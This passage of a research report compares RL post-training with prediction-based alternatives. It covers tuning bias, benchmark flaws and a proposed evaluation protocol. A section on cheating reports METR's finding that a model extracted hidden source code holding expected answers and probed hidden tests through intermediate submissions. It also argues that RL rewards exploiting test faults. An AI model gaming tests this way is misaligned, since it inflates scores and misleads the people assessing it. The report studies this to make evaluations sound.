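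After this search, no optimizer was more than 1.4 times as fast as AdamW, and at 1.2 billion parameters the advantage was only about 1.1 times. The trend suggests that Muon, one of the best newer optimizers, would be slightly worse than AdamW at 7 billion parameters with the usual amount of data. Weak baselines explain most of the gap between these results and earlier claims. Many researchers had copied AdamW's settings from the GPT-3 recipe, and changing only the learning rate in that recipe made a 100-million-parameter model train up to twice as fast, so that setting alone could account for a claimed twofold advantage.

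Using the same settings for both methods does not make a comparison fair. Wen and colleagues found that Lion, an optimizer similar to AdamW, works best with about six times as much weight decay, a setting that pulls the weights towards zero. SFT and RL differ far more than these two optimizers do, so each needs its own search for good settings. In the same study, optimizer rankings could reverse late in training as the learning rate fell, so only finished runs give a reliable comparison.

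When two methods are equally good, the one given more trials tends to look better if researchers report only the best trial. Suppose both methods' scores vary between trials with a standard deviation of 4 points. The best of three trials is on average 3.4 points above the mean, and the best of thirty is 8.2 points above. The method with thirty trials therefore appears 4.8 points better. If a tenfold increase in compute adds 10 points, that gap is equivalent to a threefold increase. If the variation is noise, the advantage disappears when researchers test the chosen model on new problems. If some settings really are better, the advantage remains, but the other method could have gained it too with as many trials.

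Giving two methods the same number of trials is not enough to tune them equally if one has a better search. A plot of the best score so far against the number of trials shows the difference. *Rethinking Pre-pretraining* (2026) has such a plot for two programs that search for good pretraining settings, both covering the same range of settings from the same starting point. LLMTuna reached a loss of 0.9780 bits per byte of text at its tenth trial. The other program, a standard method, reached 0.9808 at its twenty-second trial and did not improve in the remaining eight.

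### Which way the bias runs

Companies and universities have put far more effort into RL than into the predictors that a developer might use instead. Developers have refined pretraining for years, but they have neglected the work that comes after it, such as writing prompts for base models, collecting worked solutions produced without any use of RL, and developing methods for selecting among samples. If tuning matters here as much as it does for optimizers, current comparisons probably overstate both the CEG of RL and the alignment tax of forgoing it.

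Some comparisons have the opposite bias. Chaudhry, for example, tuned rejection-sampling fine-tuning more thoroughly than GRPO. Khatri and colleagues found that some RL recipes fall well short of what RL can do. Baselines distilled from an RL-trained teacher also make the tax look smaller.

The bias is therefore clearest where the baseline is a bare base model. An overstatement of 5 to 15 points is plausible there, given how much prompts and temperature changed the Qwen models' scores. If scores rise 10 points for each tenfold increase in pretraining compute, that would inflate the CEG by a factor of 3 to 32. If they rise 30 points, the factor would be 1.5 to 3. Where the baseline is a carefully tuned SFT model, even the direction of the bias is hard to determine.

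How much this matters depends on the decision. A developer choosing a method this year faces the tax with predictors as they are, including whatever part of it comes from neglect. Someone deciding whether to fund research on predictors wants to know what the tax would be if both methods had received equal effort, and existing comparisons can't show that.

### Broken tasks and cheating

Careful tuning does not help if the benchmark marks answers wrongly. SWE-bench Pro tests whether models can make changes to real software, and the best pass rate on its 731 public tasks rose from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. OpenAI recommended SWE-bench Pro in *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) because test problems from SWE-bench Verified had increasingly leaked into training data, but it withdrew the recommendation in July 2026. OpenAI's *Separating signal from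 noise in coding evaluations* reports an audit in which AI agents and a researcher judged 27.4% of the tasks broken, while experienced engineers judged 34.1% broken.

The faults can make scores too low or too high. Some tests reject correct solutions because they require details that the task never mentioned, and some task descriptions omit requirements or point to the wrong behaviour. Other tests check so little that an incomplete solution passes. The engineers considered such weak tests the main problem in 9.4% of all tasks.

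These figures imply that models pass many of the broken tasks. If 34.1% of tasks are broken, 65.9% are sound, so a pass rate of 80.3% must include at least 14.4 points from broken tasks. With the lower estimate of 27.4%, broken tasks contribute at least 7.7 points. Weak tests alone can't account for 14.4 points, so models must also have met some unstated requirements, perhaps by guessing a project's conventions or remembering the original change.

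Impossible tasks cause little error in a CEG calculated from a straight-line fit. If 30% of tasks are impossible, a gain of 10 points on the sound tasks appears as 7 points, but the slope of the pretraining curve shrinks in the same proportion. An S-shaped curve with a ceiling of 100% would be wrong, because it would place a score of 68% far from the ceiling when the actual ceiling is 70%. Weak tests are a more serious problem for a comparison with RL. A model trained on unit tests may have learned to write whatever passes them, so it could gain more from weak tests than a model that predicts what careful programmers would write.

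Cheating causes a more serious version of the same problem. METR (2026) tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol on its software tasks to estimate the model's time horizon. This is the length of task, measured by how long it takes a human, at which the model succeeds half the time. METR detected more cheating than in any other public model it had tested with the same set-up. In one task, the model extracted hidden source code that contained the expected answer. In others, it used intermediate submissions to learn what the hidden tests checked.

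| Treatment of cheating attempts | Time horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| As failures, METR's usual method | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Left out of the data | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| As successes | over 270 hours | outside the range METR considers reliable |

The largest of the three estimates is at least 24 times the smallest, although all three are for the same model and attempts. METR considers none of them robust. Counting cheating as failure may underrate the model, since it might have solved some of those tasks without cheating. Counting it as success measures a different skill. Excluding the attempts that involved cheating removes all the data for several of the long tasks that matter most for the estimate. METR also says that the amount of cheating depends on how the prompts and instructions are worded.

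Cheating biases a comparison between RL and prediction in RL's favor, because training that rewards passing a test also rewards exploiting the test's faults. Suppose an RL-trained model passes 50% of a benchmark's tasks, including 10% that it passes by cheating. If each tenfold increase in pretraining compute adds 10 percentage points, counting those passes makes the model's CEG ten times higher. A predictor that cheated less would then seem to carry a larger tax, even if its answers were just as useful.

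### A protocol for comparing prediction and reinforcement learning

A developer with its own base models could avoid most of these errors and would know which model an RL run started from. The following steps combine practices from the audits with the requirements of the CEG.

1. **Build the pretraining curve.** Train at least four base models of different sizes with the same data mixture and a compute-optimal amount of text. Fix the training text before anyone writes the final test problems.
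2. **Give each method the same tuning budget.** Compare RL with the best prompt for the base model, SFT on a stated source of examples, and selection among samples. Count the compute of failed runs, use the same search program for each method, and add an RL run with random rewards as a control.
3. **Report performance as a function of trials.** Show the best score after 1, 3, 10 and 30 trials. Choose settings on one set of problems and report the results on another that nobody used for tuning.
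4. **Match inference compute.** Give every system the same number of operations per question, or plot its score at several budgets. Choose the best temperature and prompt for each model separately.
5. **Use several benchmarks, each with its own curve.** Include subjects that RL did not train on, and publish the number of points that a tenfold increase in pretraining brings on each. Have people check the tasks, and report scores with cheating counted as failure and as success.
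6. **Report intervals.** Repeat training and testing with different seeds, and recalculate the CEG for many random samples of runs and problems. Where the RL-trained model outscores every base model, give the largest ratio that the data directly supports as a lower bound and mark anything higher as an extrapolation.

In the hypothetical example at the start of this report, RL raised the model's score from 40% to 55%. Each tenfold increase in pretraining compute adds 10 points, so the CEG was 32. Suppose the standard error is 2 points for the gain and 1 point for the slope. The base-10 logarithm of the CEG is then 1.5, with a standard error of about 0.25, and the 95% interval for the CEG runs from 10 to 98. Allowing for a possible bend in the curve would widen the interval further.

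Researchers have already done equal tuning on this scale for small models. *JumpStart Your Policy Learning with Lessons from 160,000 Training Runs* (2026) tuned predictive and RL methods on 114 datasets of control tasks. The predictive methods included decision transformers and behaviour cloning, which imitates recorded actions as SFT imitates solutions. To set each method's training time, the researchers lengthened trial runs until the reward stopped rising. They found almost no tendency for the best settings to lie at the edge of the search range, which would have been a sign that the range was too narrow.

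For language models, tuning would use most of the compute. Suppose pretraining the base models takes C, C/10, C/100 and C/1,000, and one RL run takes 20% as much compute as pretraining its base model. Thirty RL trials at every size would take 6.7 C, and an equal budget for the predictors would take another 6.7 C. With 1.1 C for pretraining, the study would take about fourteen times the compute of the largest pretraining run.

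Tuning only the three smaller models and carrying the best settings over to the largest would take much less compute. With three final runs per method on the largest model, the total would be about 3.6 C, including 1.1 C of pretraining that a developer may already have done. Carrying settings over worked well for optimizers. When Wen and colleagues checked their predicted settings with a full search at 1.2 billion parameters, the losses differed by at most 0.003. But *Automatic Configuration of LLM Post-Training Pipelines* (2026) warns that early results from SFT may be a poor guide to the results after RL, so a developer can't safely discard settings halfway through such a pipeline. The compute estimates also leave out people's time for checking tasks and writing solutions, which could be the larger expense for a predictor without an RL-trained teacher.

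Equal tuning budgets do not make the comparison fair, because the search for RL settings starts from recipes that many teams have improved over several years, while the search for a predictor starts from much less. A developer can find a better learning rate in thirty trials, but not a training method that nobody has invented. The developer could run more trials of both and see which is still improving, though this would show only how much more could be gained from the settings being searched.

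The protocol also can't produce a CEG for tasks that no base model can do at any size, or show that a multiplier measured on four small models holds for a model a thousand times larger. It doesn't determine which predictors are safe enough to serve as the alternative.
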